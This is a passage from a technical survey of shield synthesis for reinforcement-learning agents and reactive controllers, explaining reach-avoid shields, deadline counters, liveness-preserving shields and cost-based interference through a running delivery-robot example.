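Because the proof uses p, it also assumes that the environment's responses have fixed probabilities. If an opponent controls the environment instead, the outcome depends on how the engineers computed B. Here B is the winning region of a game, so in every state some permitted action brings the agent closer to Goal whatever the opponent does. An agent that chooses at random will eventually pick enough of these actions in a row to reach Goal, as long as the opponent can't foresee its choices.

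Fairness assumptions don't provide this protection. Suppose there is a door between Corridor and Goal, and the shield relies on the assumption that the door is open infinitely often. The goal is then achievable from Dock and Corridor, because the robot can enter Corridor and keep trying to advance until the door opens. Now suppose an opponent opens the door whenever the robot is at Dock and shuts it whenever the robot enters Corridor. A robot that chooses between advance and back at random eventually goes back on every trip. The door then opens infinitely often, as the assumption requires, but the robot never makes a delivery because it doesn't keep trying to advance for as long as the door stays shut.

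### When the agent isn't sure where it is

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) extends these shields to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent can observe only part of its environment. The specification requires that the probability of ever entering an "avoid" state be 0 and the probability of reaching a "reach" state be 1.

The shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the agent could be in, given what it has done and observed. It permits an action only if every belief support that could result is in the winning region for the specification. Sometimes this means keeping the agent from becoming uncertain about its state. Suppose two corridors look alike, but a left turn leads to Goal in one and to a trap in the other, while a right turn does the opposite. The agent can reach Goal from either corridor if it knows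 which one it is in. If it doesn't know and can't find out, no policy reaches Goal with probability 1, so the shield has to keep the agent from getting into this situation.

The paper calls a region deadlock-free if the agent can always stay inside it. A region is productive if it is deadlock-free and every belief support in it has a path to the goal that stays inside the region. For the delivery robot, Alcove on its own is deadlock-free but not productive. A deadlock-free region is enough for a safety specification, but keeping the goal within reach requires a productive one.

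Junges and colleagues point out that an agent can stay put forever even in a productive region. Their theorem therefore also requires the policy to be fair, meaning that if the agent returns to a belief support infinitely often, it must take every permitted action there infinitely often. Every fair policy behind the shield reaches the goal with probability 1. To see why, suppose that an agent keeps returning to some situation without reaching the goal. It then takes every permitted action there again and again, including the one that starts a path to the goal. So it also keeps returning to the next situation on that path, and by the same argument to every later one, until it reaches the goal.

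*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) omits this condition and states that an agent is guaranteed to meet the specification if it stays within a productive region. But the robot that waits at Dock stays within such a region without meeting the specification.

The guarantee covers only one arrival, because the specification is met once the agent reaches the goal. On the map where return leads to Alcove, a reach-avoid shield would let the robot make its single delivery, and that would meet the specification.

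These shields don't need exact probabilities, only the list of transitions that can occur, but this list has to be more accurate than for a safety shield. Carr and colleagues prove that a safety shield, which only avoids bad states, remains correct if the model contains transitions that don't exist in reality. For a reach-avoid shield, they require the model to have exactly the right transitions. For example, if the robot's map wrongly showed a way out of Alcove, a safety shield would still prevent every crash, but a reach-avoid shield would permit the action turn and let the robot trap itself.

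Computing the region is difficult because the number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues therefore search for simple policies that are certain to reach the goal, and add the belief supports they cover to the region. Later policies can use any part of the region as a shortcut to the goal. In one test, a robot had to collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones. The problem had only 816 states but about 8 × 10²⁵ belief supports. The method found a region in under 13 minutes, while a standard verification tool failed to finish within the 15-minute limit. If the method misses part of the largest possible region, the shield blocks more than it has to, but the goal stays reachable.

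The researchers then let agents move at random behind these shields. None entered an avoid state, and all reached their targets, though only after many steps. The theorem sets no limit on the number of steps, while each attempt by Carr and colleagues' random agent in the Evade world presumably had one, so that agent's low success rate doesn't contradict the theorem. Carr and colleagues mention that engineers can also compute shields for goals with a finite time limit, which guarantee arrival within a known number of steps.

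## Can progress be rewritten as a safety property?

A safety shield can guarantee deliveries if the owner accepts a deadline in place of "eventually". For example, a rule could require the robot to visit Goal again within ten steps of each visit. If the robot misses that deadline, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule is therefore a safety property, and every run that obeys it also satisfies GF Goal.

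Computer scientists call such requirements bounded liveness. In LTL, F≤k p means that p holds now or within the next k steps. *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) points out that this is only shorthand for p ∨ X(p ∨ X(p ∨ …)) with k nested X operators. The robot's rule is G F≤9 Goal. The bound is 9 because, one step after a visit, the robot has nine more steps in which to reach the goal again. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same distinction in computer security, noting that "nobody is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, while "nobody is denied it for longer than a fixed maximum waiting time" is. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traces this shift towards safety to an unstated assumption that time always moves on.

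### Adding a counter to the state

Engineers can compute a shield for a deadline with the usual backward search if they add a counter to the state. For the robot, the counter holds the number of steps since the last visit to Goal. It starts at 1, as if the robot had just come back to Dock from a delivery, and resets to 0 at Goal. With a limit of k steps, a state is unsafe if it is Crash or if the count has reached k anywhere except at Goal.

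For k = 10, the first round of the search adds Dock with a count of 9, because the robot would need two more steps to reach Goal and has only one. It also adds Alcove with a count of 9. Later rounds add Alcove with counts of 8, 7 and so on, until Alcove is dangerous at every count. The shield therefore blocks turn, although the rule doesn't mention Alcove.

| State | Steps since the last visit to Goal | Permitted actions |
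|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 to 7 | wait, go |
| Dock | 8 | go |
| Corridor | 2 to 7 | advance, back |
| Corridor | 8 or 9 | advance |
| Goal | 0 | return |

A delivery cycle takes three steps, so the robot has seven spare steps. It can use them to wait seven times at Dock, or to make three trips to Corridor and back and wait once. Until these steps run out, the shield blocks only push and turn. Once the count reaches 8, the shield allows only one action in each state until the next delivery, which restores the seven spare steps.

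With k = 3 there are no spare steps, so the shield dictates every move: go, advance, return. With k = 2 no delivery cycle fits into two steps, so the search marks every state as dangerous and the engineers learn before deployment that no such shield exists.

Because the deadline is a safety property, the shield still leaves the robot an action at every step and allows every run that avoids crashes and meets the deadline. Ehlers's deviation counter also guarantees deliveries, but it controls their timing less exactly. It counts a two-step trip to Corridor and back as one deviation, so a limit of seven deviations permits gaps of up to 17 steps.

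### Deadlines in real time

Real machines have deadlines in seconds rather than steps. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) builds shields from timed automata, which are finite-state machines with continuously running clocks that certain transitions reset. One example is a light switch that must blink at least once every 3 time units while it is off.

A shield that corrects outputs copies the switch's behaviour until any further delay would make a violation unavoidable. It may then take over with what the researchers call a last-chance action. The switch might have blinked in time on its own, but the shield can't predict this. A shield that offers a list of permitted actions includes "delay" until the limit, then removes it.

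Removing an option is enough only if the agent then has to do something else. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) studies monitors that can halt a system but not act for it. It gives the example of a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within 3 time units. This is a safety property, but such a monitor can't enforce it, because the monitor can't stop time from passing and halting the system doesn't deliver anything.

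The delivery robot has to take one of the permitted actions at every step, so the shield can make it go by blocking "wait". If the robot could also fail to respond, the shield would need to be able to start the motors itself. Agent-C, the guard for language-model agents, couldn't enforce a deadline, because the error call it falls back on changes nothing.

### What the counter costs to compute

If the shield can observe the state, as it can for the robot, a deadline of k steps multiplies the number of states by about k. The water tank's 602 states would become about 60,000 with a deadline of 100 steps, and a second goal with its own deadline would multiply them again. Search time grows in the same proportion, so one or two moderate deadlines are feasible.

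The hardware shields of Könighofer and colleagues have a harder task because they treat the system as a black box. After a wrong output, the shield must hand back control quickly without knowing which correct output was intended. It therefore tracks the set of states the system could be in if it had produced a correct output. For a specification with n states, there can be up to 2ⁿ such sets.

The researchers measured the overhead on common specification patterns, putting a bound on each "eventually". They also tried a variant with a fail-safe mode. If a second error occurs before the shield has handed back control, this variant keeps enforcing the specification but stops trying to return control to the system.

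| Pattern | Bound | Specification states | Time with / without fail-safe mode | Logic gates with / without fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p happens eventually | 256 | 259 | 33 s / 39 s | 134 / 106 |
| If q ever happens, p happens at or after some q | 64 | 67 | 0.37 s / 0.58 s | 349 / 114 |
| The same | 256 | 259 | 34 s / 38 s | 890 / 150 |
| Whenever q holds without r, p follows before r | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s / 168 s | 2,901 / 49,840 |

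The last pattern has by far the smallest bound in the table but the largest shield. Könighofer and colleagues explain that after an error, the shield has to track many states for some patterns and few for others. For "p happens eventually", the only possible error is to miss the deadline. The only correct output at that point was p, so the shield has one state to follow. In the last pattern, producing r too early is also an error. The correct output could have been p, which would have ended the countdown, or neither signal, which would have continued it. The shield has to follow both possibilities, and further errors and new countdowns add more.

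The fail-safe mode uses a single state in place of all the sets that a second error would create. For the last pattern, this made the computation about 31 times faster and the circuit 17 times smaller. For the other patterns, it saved little time and made the circuits larger. But with this mode, the system may never regain control after two errors in quick succession.

Large bounds take a lot of computing time even for the easy patterns. In the second pattern, raising the bound from 64 to 256 multiplied the computing time by 65 without the fail-safe mode and by 92 with it.

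### Forbidding repetition

A rule against loops is another way to state progress as safety. Kim and colleagues first describe it for an agent on a line divided into regions. After visiting a region, the agent must not visit it again for i steps, and a violation shows as soon as the agent returns too early. Their navigation robot's rule works the same way, forbidding it from repeating recent actions in the same place.

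This rule doesn't mention the goal, so what it achieves depends on the map and the length of the memory. Suppose the delivery robot must not repeat any action in the same state that it took there within the last m steps:

- With m = 2, the robot can't wait twice in a row, but it can wait, go, go back, and repeat this forever. Each action recurs only after three steps, so the rule never applies, and the robot never delivers.
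- With m = 3, going back leaves the robot without a permitted action soon afterwards, so a shield that avoids deadlocks has to block back. The robot then delivers every four steps. It could do so every three, but the rule also counts the delivery cycle as repetition and forces one pointless wait.
- With m = 4, the robot runs out of permitted actions whatever it does, so no shield exists.

A larger map has many more cycles that miss the goal, and a short memory excludes only the short ones, so the loop rule doesn't guarantee that the agent arrives. Consistent with this, when Kim and colleagues added the rule to their collision rules, the success rates of their four agents with working sensors rose by only two or three percentage points, to between 79% and 90%. Those gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The agent without a distance sensor gained the most but still failed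 in more than half of its attempts.

### When no deadline is possible

Designers who set a deadline must choose k themselves, because GF Goal does not specify it. If the map is finite and the shield knows the state, a workable k exists whenever the robot can guarantee endless deliveries, and the designers can find the smallest one. From any state in the winning region B, the robot can guarantee reaching Goal without visiting any state twice, so k never has to exceed the number of states in B. In the robot's case, B has 3 states, and the smallest workable k is also 3.

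Other goals may be achievable, but not within any fixed number of steps k. Kupferman and colleagues give an example that amounts to a lamp and a sensor. The lamp must be on whenever the sensor is on, must go off when the sensor first goes off, and must eventually stay on for good. It can meet all three requirements by going off for one step when the sensor first does, then staying on. But the environment decides when the sensor goes off, so no k limits the time until the lamp stays on for good.

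The same paper shows how to check whether some bound exists without guessing it. The designers give the controller an extra output, a colour that it must keep switching between red and green. They require each promised event to happen before the colour has changed more than twice. This is an ordinary LTL specification. If a controller with finite memory meets it, the time between colour changes has a limit. Otherwise the controller would eventually return to an earlier memory state without changing colour, and the environment could keep it in that cycle forever. In the worst case, the check is no harder than ordinary LTL synthesis.

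A pessimistic model of the environment can rule out every deadline. Suppose a door separates Corridor from Goal, and the designers assume only that it is open infinitely often. For any k, the door may stay shut for the next k steps without violating the assumption. The mine pump has the same problem, because the methane may take longer to clear than any deadline allows. To get a deadline for the robot, the designers also need one for the door, such as "the door is never shut for more than five steps in a row". Unlike the original assumption, this one can be proved false in six steps.

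Even when a shield exists, planning for the worst case can reduce the reward. Bloem and colleagues trained an agent to control a line of cars behind a leader. Each car had to stay between 5 and 200 metres behind the one ahead, so it couldn't park while the leader drove on. The simulated leader accelerated and braked at random, so it was unlikely to brake at full force to a standstill. Unshielded agents took advantage of this and earned considerably more during training than shielded ones, whose shield always left room for such a stop. When the researchers tested both groups with a shield, the agents trained without one still earned more than those trained with one in lines of every length, for example 608 against 342 with ten cars. The researchers say this effect needs more experiments.

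### Deadlines and probabilities

Suppose that advance fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot in Corridor. A worst-case model must allow for advance failing every time, so no deadline is realizable. But a robot that leaves Dock immediately has eight attempts before a ten-step deadline expires, and misses it with probability 10⁻⁸.

A shield with a probability threshold can account for the chance that an attempt fails. The shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built for uncertain transition probabilities limit the probability that a safety automaton ever enters a forbidden state, and "deadline missed" can be such a state. The limit then determines how long the robot can wait. A robot that waits seven times has one attempt left to leave, and misses the deadline with probability 0.1. If it waits five times, it has three attempts, and the probability is 0.001.

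This works only for a limited number of deliveries. If the robot never wastes a step, its risk of missing at least one deadline in the first million deliveries is about 1%. In an endless run, it will eventually miss one with probability 1, so it cannot meet any limit below 1 on the probability of ever being late.

A threshold on reaching Goal at all, with no deadline, would avoid this problem. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, present shields for a language of probabilistic requirements called CPCTL, but this language cannot express such a threshold. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, had defined it as part of the safe fragment of a larger logic, in which every violation shows in finite time. CPCTL has no ordinary "until", only a restricted form of "weak until". The formula p W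 q holds if p holds until q does, or if p holds forever. The nearest one can get to "reach Goal with probability at least 0.9" is therefore

P≥0.9(true W Goal),

and a robot that waits at Dock forever satisfies this, because "true" always holds.

No other CPCTL formula would make the robot finish its task. Ohlmann and colleagues show that every CPCTL formula contains a basic condition on the current state, and that a run which always meets this condition satisfies the whole formula. If Dock doesn't meet the condition, the formula is already false there; otherwise, the robot can satisfy it by waiting at Dock. According to the same paper, linear programming can handle thresholds on reaching goals in polynomial time, but this produces a policy that meets the thresholds, not a shield for a policy that an agent has learned.

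What the CPCTL shields add is nesting. The experiments in *SC2* used the requirement

P≥q(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)), with q = 0.5 or 0.9.

With probability at least q, the agent must always remain in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. The researchers suggest that a human could take over in the other states. The shield enforces this requirement in much the same way as the shields for uncertain transition probabilities enforce their risk budget, except that it keeps a promised probability of success for each part of the formula. It accepts only promised probabilities that a computation before training has shown to be achievable.

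The researchers trained agents in four environments, including a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states even in simplified form. The requirement holds by construction throughout training, so they report only the reward. In one grid world, the agent earns a point for entering certain coloured regions. The shield limits the risk from bombs, but only the reward gives the agent a reason to enter those regions.

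Another environment, a media-streaming task, shows how to express a deadline in CPCTL. A counter records how often the agent has chosen the fast transmission rate, and states become unsafe when the count exceeds half the episode's length. A counter of steps since the last delivery would work the same way. Waiting at Dock would then change the robot's state, because the count would rise until the state was labelled "late".

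### Hurrying and being late

A deadline can make a robot take risks that the shield's model leaves out. Suppose the corridor is crowded half of the time, independently at each step, and a trip has a collision risk of 1% when the corridor is crowded and 0.1% when it is clear. A robot with no deadline can always wait for a clear corridor. With k = 10, it can check eight times before it has to leave, and its average risk per trip rises only from 0.1% to 0.104%. With k = 3, it has to leave at once, and the risk is 0.55%. A deadline can also override any other good reason for waiting that the specification doesn't mention, such as a low battery.

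The deadline also changes the requirement. A robot that delivers every 11 steps forever does what the owner originally asked, but it breaks the ten-step rule in its first cycle. One late delivery breaks the rule permanently, whereas GF Goal can still be satisfied after any delay. If the door jams for longer than the model allows, a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues would stop requiring deliveries once the robot missed a deadline, unless the designers also specified that the counter then restarts.

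## Can a shield avoid destroying progress the agent would make by itself?

A deadline forces progress on every agent, including one that would have finished its task without it. Könighofer and colleagues set a more modest aim in their 2017 article: a shield's corrections must not destroy the progress a system already makes. The definition refers to a set of liveness properties that the engineers choose:

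*A shield preserves the set if every property in it that the system satisfies without the shield still holds with the shield.*

This differs from the "liveness-preserving" shields of Georgescu and colleagues, which keep goals achievable.

### An arbiter that loses a resource

The article's example is an arbiter, a circuit that grants clients access to shared resources. The engineers don't have its full specification, but they know that it grants each of resources 1 and 2 infinitely often. In LTL, these properties are GF a₁ and GF a₂.

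The shield enforces a safety rule. When a request arrives in a certain state, the arbiter must immediately grant exactly one of the two resources. Without a request, any output is allowed.

Suppose a request arrives every second step and the arbiter always responds by granting both resources. The first four steps below repeat forever. The last row shows a different shield, which alternates between the resources.

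| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | no | yes | no | yes |
| Arbiter grants | nothing | 1 and 2 | nothing | 1 and 2 |
| Shield that favours resource 2 | nothing | 2 | nothing | 2 |
| Shield that alternates | nothing | 1 | nothing | 2 |

At step 2, the arbiter breaks the rule, and the shield has to withdraw one of the grants. The shield in the third row withdraws resource 1. At step 3, it passes on the arbiter's output unchanged, so the deviation lasts only one step. The same thing happens at step 4 and at every later request.

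Each correction is necessary, obeys the rule and is as short as possible. Yet clients never get resource 1, which the arbiter granted infinitely often. No single correction causes this, because after any finite number of them the shield could still start granting resource 1 from time to time.

The alternating shield preserves both properties for any arbiter, provided that the rule applies in the same way after either grant, so that every correction lasts one step. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whose turn it is. If the shield makes infinitely many corrections, those corrections alone grant each resource infinitely often. If it makes only finitely many, its output matches the arbiter's from some step on, and the steps before that don't affect what happens infinitely often.

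Without the extra bit, the shield would have to respond the same way every time a situation recurred. Flipping a coin for each correction would also work, though only with probability 1.

A shield can preserve a liveness property and still slow progress. The arbiter granted each resource every two steps, and the alternating shield grants each one every four. A shield that chose resource 1 in only one of every million corrections would also meet the definition.

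Shields for several agents have a similar problem. Könighofer's slides *Shield Synthesis for AI* (2019) list "fair shielding" as a goal for such shields, meaning that they should not keep interfering with the same agent. If two warehouse robots meet in an aisle and the shield always stops the same one, that robot may never arrive. *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) assigns costs to the ways of correcting an error, so that engineers can compute the one with the lowest cost.

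### Ending each correction

Könighofer and colleagues build the liveness-preserving shield on top of their ordinary hardware shield, which must hand back control soon after an error. How soon it can do so depends on which correction it makes.

Suppose the traffic-light controller turns both lights green by mistake, then shows green only to the first road for the next two steps. If the shield corrects the mistake by giving green only to the second road, it can't follow the controller at the next step, because both lights must be red before the green passes from one road to the other. It therefore deviates for two steps. If it instead turns both lights red, it can follow the controller at the next step.

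A shield is k-stabilizing if it deviates for at most k steps in a row after each wrong output. To compute one, engineers add a flag to the game, which is up while the shield recovers from an error. The shield may change outputs only while the flag is up, and it must bring the flag down infinitely often. This last requirement is a Büchi objective, like the robot's GF Goal.

The objective doesn't include k, but the game graph is finite, so a shield with finite memory that meets the objective can't take arbitrarily long to recover. Könighofer and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm for Büchi games finds the smallest possible k.

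### Combining the two conditions

A liveness-preserving shield must end its deviations and also keep the listed properties. Könighofer and colleagues express both conditions as Streett pairs. A Streett pair consists of two sets of states, E and F. A run satisfies the pair if

GF E → GF F,

that is, if it visits F infinitely often whenever it visits E infinitely often.

In the condition on deviations, called the shielding pair, E contains every state and F contains the states where the recovery flag is down. Every run visits E infinitely often, so the flag must be down infinitely often.

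The liveness-preservation pair takes more work:

1. The engineers turn each liveness property into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a trace and must visit certain accepting states infinitely often.
2. They run two copies of each automaton side by side. One reads the arbiter's own outputs and the other reads the shield's corrected outputs.
3. They require that if all the properties hold for the arbiter's outputs, then all of them hold for the corrected outputs. For the arbiter, this has the form (GF p₁ ∧ GF p₂) → (GF q₁ ∧ GF q₂), like the liveness part of a GR(1) specification.
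4. They use counters to reduce this formula to a single pair. One counter waits until the arbiter has granted resource 1, then until it has granted resource 2, and then starts a new round. Another does the same for the corrected outputs. E contains the states in which the arbiter's counter completes a round, and F those in which the shield's counter does.

When the arbiter grants both resources at every request, its counter completes infinitely many rounds. The shield that favours resource 2 fails the condition because its own counter stays at resource 1 forever. With the alternating shield, the counter completes a round every four steps.

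The counting method comes from *Robustness in the presence of liveness* (2010). With n properties, it can make the resulting system up to (n + 1)² times larger, or up to 9 times for the arbiter.

The last step combines everything into one game, which the shield wins only if both pairs hold. A winning strategy gives a shield that enforces the safety rule, recovers within some fixed number of steps, k, and preserves the liveness properties as step 3 defines them. Könighofer and colleagues' proof that k is minimal covers only the simpler game without the liveness-preservation pair.

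Sometimes there is no winning strategy. For example, if the safety rule forbade resource 1, no shield could preserve GF a₁. In other cases, the shield can't guarantee recovery. The researchers tried to compute ordinary shields for nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that controls access to a shared data connection. For three of them, no k-stabilizing shield existed. Adding a liveness condition can only make such a game harder to win.

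The shield proposed for these cases, called an admissible shield, recovers as quickly as possible if the system cooperates. But where the combined game has no winning strategy, it can't guarantee both conditions for every system either.

The article reports no experiments with liveness-preserving shields. Its hardware measurements, including those with deadlines, all cover ordinary k-stabilizing and admissible shields. The slowest bus-arbiter shield took 786 seconds to compute, from a safety specification with only 23 states. A liveness-preserving version would presumably take longer, because it adds two copies of every liveness automaton and the counters.

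### What the engineers have to list

The shield preserves only the properties on the list. If the engineers had known about GF a₂ but not GF a₁, the shield that favours resource 2 would have passed the check. The usual way to protect unlisted properties is to make the shield deviate as rarely as possible, but that did not preserve GF a₁ in this example.

Listing too many properties can also be a problem. The definition requires the shield to preserve each listed property that the system satisfies, but the condition in the game requires this only if the system satisfies all of them. Suppose the engineers add the property that the arbiter grants a third resource infinitely often, and this arbiter never grants it. The left side of the condition is then false, so the shield may withhold resource 1 forever, even though the definition still requires it to preserve GF a₁.

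Using a separate Streett pair for each property would remove this discrepancy but greatly increase the time bound. For k pairs on a graph with N states, the bound in *Robustness in the presence of liveness* contains the factor Nᵏ · k!, so each additional pair multiplies the bound by more than N.

The method also can't handle every liveness property. It uses deterministic automata, whose next state depends only on the current state and the next step of the trace. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express "eventually p holds forever", so the engineers couldn't list the requirement that a lamp eventually stays on for good.

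### Agents that stall by themselves

If the arbiter itself stops granting resource 1, the condition no longer constrains the shield. Likewise, a robot that waits at Dock forever has no progress to preserve, so the shield lets it wait.

A trained system can do well at its task and still lack a liveness property. In an example from Könighofer's slides, a traffic-light controller trained to minimize total waiting time may never give the farm road a green light. If few cars use that road, making them wait adds little to the total. A liveness-preserving shield would leave this controller's behaviour unchanged, because the farm road got no green light without the shield either.

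The method is therefore most useful for systems that engineers already trust to make progress, such as an arbiter that has been proven to serve every client but occasionally breaks a safety rule because of a fault. For a learned policy, engineers would first have to show that it keeps making progress without the shield.

### What would the robot have done?

In the hardware setting, the arbiter never receives the shield's corrections. It responds only to requests, so its outputs are the same with and without the shield. The shield can compare the original trace with the corrected one as both unfold.

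Even so, a correction can leave the system's internal state inconsistent with its surroundings. Könighofer and colleagues planted a bug in a bus arbiter that handled bursts of four data transfers. If the bus wasn't ready when a burst started, the arbiter counted one transfer too many. It then tried to start the next burst one step early, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter's counter still ran as if the blocked burst had begun, so no other burst could start until the counter finished.

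If this happened after every burst that went through, the shield would block every second burst. With two clients taking turns, it would always block the same client's bursts. A liveness-preserving shield would have to prevent this, for example by starting the blocked burst itself one step later.

In a physical environment, the effects of a correction can last much longer. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that may spend at most two steps in a restricted zone. When the planning software orders it to stay longer, the shield sends it to a neighbouring waypoint. The planner still issues commands as if the drone were inside the zone, so it may name a waypoint the drone can't reach directly, and the shield then has to use a longer route. If the operator keeps changing the destination, the drone may never catch up with the position the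 planner expects, so no k-stabilizing shield exists. An admissible shield lets the drone catch up when the commands make that possible, for instance when the operator tells it to stay in one place.

The drone's planner keeps issuing commands from its own assumed position, but a reinforcement learning agent observes the state that the correction produced and bases its next proposal on it. So the proofs by Alshiekh and colleagues deal with a single trace, which the shield, the learner and the environment produce together, with no separate record of what the agent would have done alone.

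We could fill this gap by imagining the run without the shield. On the delivery robot's map, the definition would then exclude almost nothing. If the robot never proposes push, the shield has nothing to correct. If it proposes push, it would have crashed without the shield and made no further deliveries, so there is no endless progress to preserve. Even the shield that traps the robot in a loop by always replacing push with back would count as liveness-preserving. This argument doesn't apply to the arbiter, which can break its safety rule and carry on.

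The definition does matter if push takes the robot to Goal by a forbidden shortcut instead of causing a crash. Without a shield, a robot that chooses go, push and return would then deliver forever. A shield that replaces push with back destroys this progress, while one that replaces it with advance preserves it.

But the shield can't determine from the robot's proposals whether the robot would have kept making deliveries forever on its own. Another robot might make a single delivery and then wait at Dock forever. If the shield always substitutes the action back, neither robot ever makes its first delivery, and both keep proposing go and push. To tell them apart, the shield would need a copy of each robot's policy and a model in which to simulate the deliveries that never took place.

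The engineers could instead apply the condition to the robot's proposals, requiring that if it infinitely often proposes an action that leads directly to Goal, it infinitely often reaches Goal. The shield can observe everything in this condition, and always substituting back would violate it. But unlike the arbiter's shield, this one can influence what the robot proposes next. If it replaces push with turn, the robot ends up in Alcove, where it can propose only wait. The shield then meets the condition by trapping the robot where it can't propose an action that leads to Goal. Georgescu and colleagues' kind of shield would prevent this by blocking turn. On a longer route, however, a shield could still meet the condition by always sending the robot back before it came within one step of Goal.

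## Can a shield push the agent towards its goal?

A liveness-preserving shield keeps the goal within reach but still lets the delivery robot wait at Dock forever. To get the robot moving, a shield has to intervene while the specification can still be satisfied. Researchers have developed two ways to decide when and how strongly it should intervene. One assigns penalties to poor performance and to interference, then minimizes their total. The other raises the probability of a useful action the longer the agent goes without taking it.

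### Putting a price on interference

A safety shield has a clear moment to act. When a system is merely performing badly, one more step without a correction rarely does much damage, so the right moment is a matter of degree. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, therefore design shields around two long-run averages. The behaviour cost measures how badly the system performs, for example by the number of waiting cars. The interference cost measures how often the shield changes the controller's action, and in the simplest version each change costs 1. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 combines them:

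λ · interference + (1 − λ) · behaviour.

The engineers compute the shield by solving a game. At each step, the controller proposes an action, the shield keeps or replaces it, and chance picks the next state. The shield player tries to minimize the expected cost and the controller player tries to maximize it, so the solution is the best shield against the worst possible controller. Avni and colleagues treat the controller as an adversary because it is a black box that may contain bugs, but they call this assumption crude because the controller and the shield usually have similar objectives.

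The game provably has an optimal strategy that needs no record of the past beyond what the cost functions already use. Engineers can store this strategy as a table, so the shield needs one look-up per step.

For the delivery robot, suppose that a safety shield already blocks push, and that every step the robot spends away from Goal has a behaviour cost of 1. The worst controller always proposes wait at Dock and back in Corridor. If the shield never interferes, the cost is 1 − λ per step. If it forces go and advance, it changes two actions in every cycle of three steps, and the robot spends two of those steps away from Goal. The cost is then

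⅔λ + ⅔(1 − λ) = ⅔.

Forcing is the better option only if λ is below 1/3. With such a λ, the optimal shield overrules every wait, even when the robot would have left one step later. With a larger λ, the shield never interferes, even to block the turn into Alcove.

There is nothing in between because Dock is the same state after one wait as after a thousand. A cost that grows with time changes this. Let each step cost as much as the number of steps since the last visit to Goal. If the shield lets the same controller wait until each delivery cycle lasts L steps, the average cost is

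(1 − λ)(L − 1)/2 + 2λ/L.

For λ = 0.9, the optimal cycle has 6 steps, including three waits. For λ = 0.99, it has 20 steps, including 17 waits. The designers end up with a deadline again, but they now set it indirectly, through how they weigh lateness against interference.

A low average cost can also imply liveness. With the first cost function, a robot that makes only finitely many deliveries has an average behaviour cost of 1, so if the shield keeps the combined cost below 1 − λ, the robot must keep delivering. The reverse doesn't hold, because a robot that waits twice as long before each delivery as before the previous one satisfies GF Goal but still has an average behaviour cost of 1.

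### The traffic light that stayed red

Avni and colleagues tested their shields on simulated traffic lights controlled by a neural network they had trained by reinforcement learning. Each junction had its own copy of the shield. The shield's model of a junction contained only the number of cars in each of four queues, up to a cap. In the model, one car leaves each queue that has a green light, and new cars arrive at random. In most tests, the behaviour cost was the difference between the numbers of cars waiting in the north–south and east–west directions. The resulting table had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the neural network.

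One of the controllers had trained on traffic with too little variety. It worked well at first, but about halfway through the simulation the main road's light turned red and stayed red, and the number of waiting cars rose sharply. With the shield in place, traffic kept flowing, and the shield changed only 20 of the controller's commands. A shield that only prevented two simultaneous green lights would not have changed any commands.

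The shield intervened because the queue on the main road raised the cost, not because the cost function requires every road to get a green light eventually. The queue acted as a counter, which the robot's Dock lacks. But the model caps the queue, which also limits the cost of a permanent red light. If λ is high enough, the lowest-cost policy is to leave the light red.

The tests with different values of λ show this limit. In traffic like that of its training, the controller did best with a shield at an intermediate value:

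| λ | What the shield did | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Changed commands more often | Longer than with a better-chosen λ |
| About 0.4 | Changed commands occasionally | Shorter than without a shield |
| Above about 0.5 | Never changed a command | Same as without a shield |

For most values of λ, the shield changed well under 10% of the commands. Frequent changes did harm because the shield relies on a simple model and makes worse decisions than the trained network. In a simulated rush hour that the controller had not trained on, the researchers penalized the shield more for cars waiting on the busy route, and most values of λ below 0.7 reduced the waiting time. In another test, the shield had to give priority to buses. A low λ shortened the buses' waits but lengthened everyone else's.

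A shield also made the choice of training data less important. The researchers trained controllers for different shares of main-road traffic, from 65% to 90%, and ran them in conditions that sometimes differed from their training. With a shield at λ = 0.4, the gap between the best and worst controllers was much smaller than without one.

The proof of optimality covers only the simplified model. Avni and colleagues assume no particular relationship between the model and the real junction, so, as they point out, a cost guaranteed in the model implies nothing about the cost on the road. The shield freed the stuck light in an experiment, but no theorem guarantees that it would free every controller that gets stuck.

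### Describing all good strategies at once

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, took another route. They describe what a large class of winning strategies has in common, without picking one of them. Their strategy templates contain three kinds of conditions:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which the agent may take only finitely often.
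- Live groups, which are sets of actions. The states in which these actions start are the group's source states. If the agent visits source states infinitely often, it must also take actions from the group infinitely often.

For the owner's combined wish, G ¬Crash and GF Goal, the template marks push and turn as unsafe. It has two live groups, one containing only go at Dock and the other containing only advance in Corridor.

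A robot that follows this template keeps delivering. If it returns to Corridor infinitely often, it must advance infinitely often, and each advance takes it to Goal. If it ever stopped returning to Corridor, it would end up waiting at Dock forever, which the live group for *go* rules out.

The template still lets the robot wait any finite number of times before each trip. A strategy that permits actions one step at a time can't allow all of these waits without also allowing an endless one, but a template can because its conditions apply to whole infinite runs. On the robot's map, the template covers every winning strategy, since a robot that delivers forever must take the actions go and advance infinitely often and can never take push or turn. But the robot can't execute a template directly. Both wait and go are compatible with it at any particular step, so something else has to decide when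 the robot leaves.

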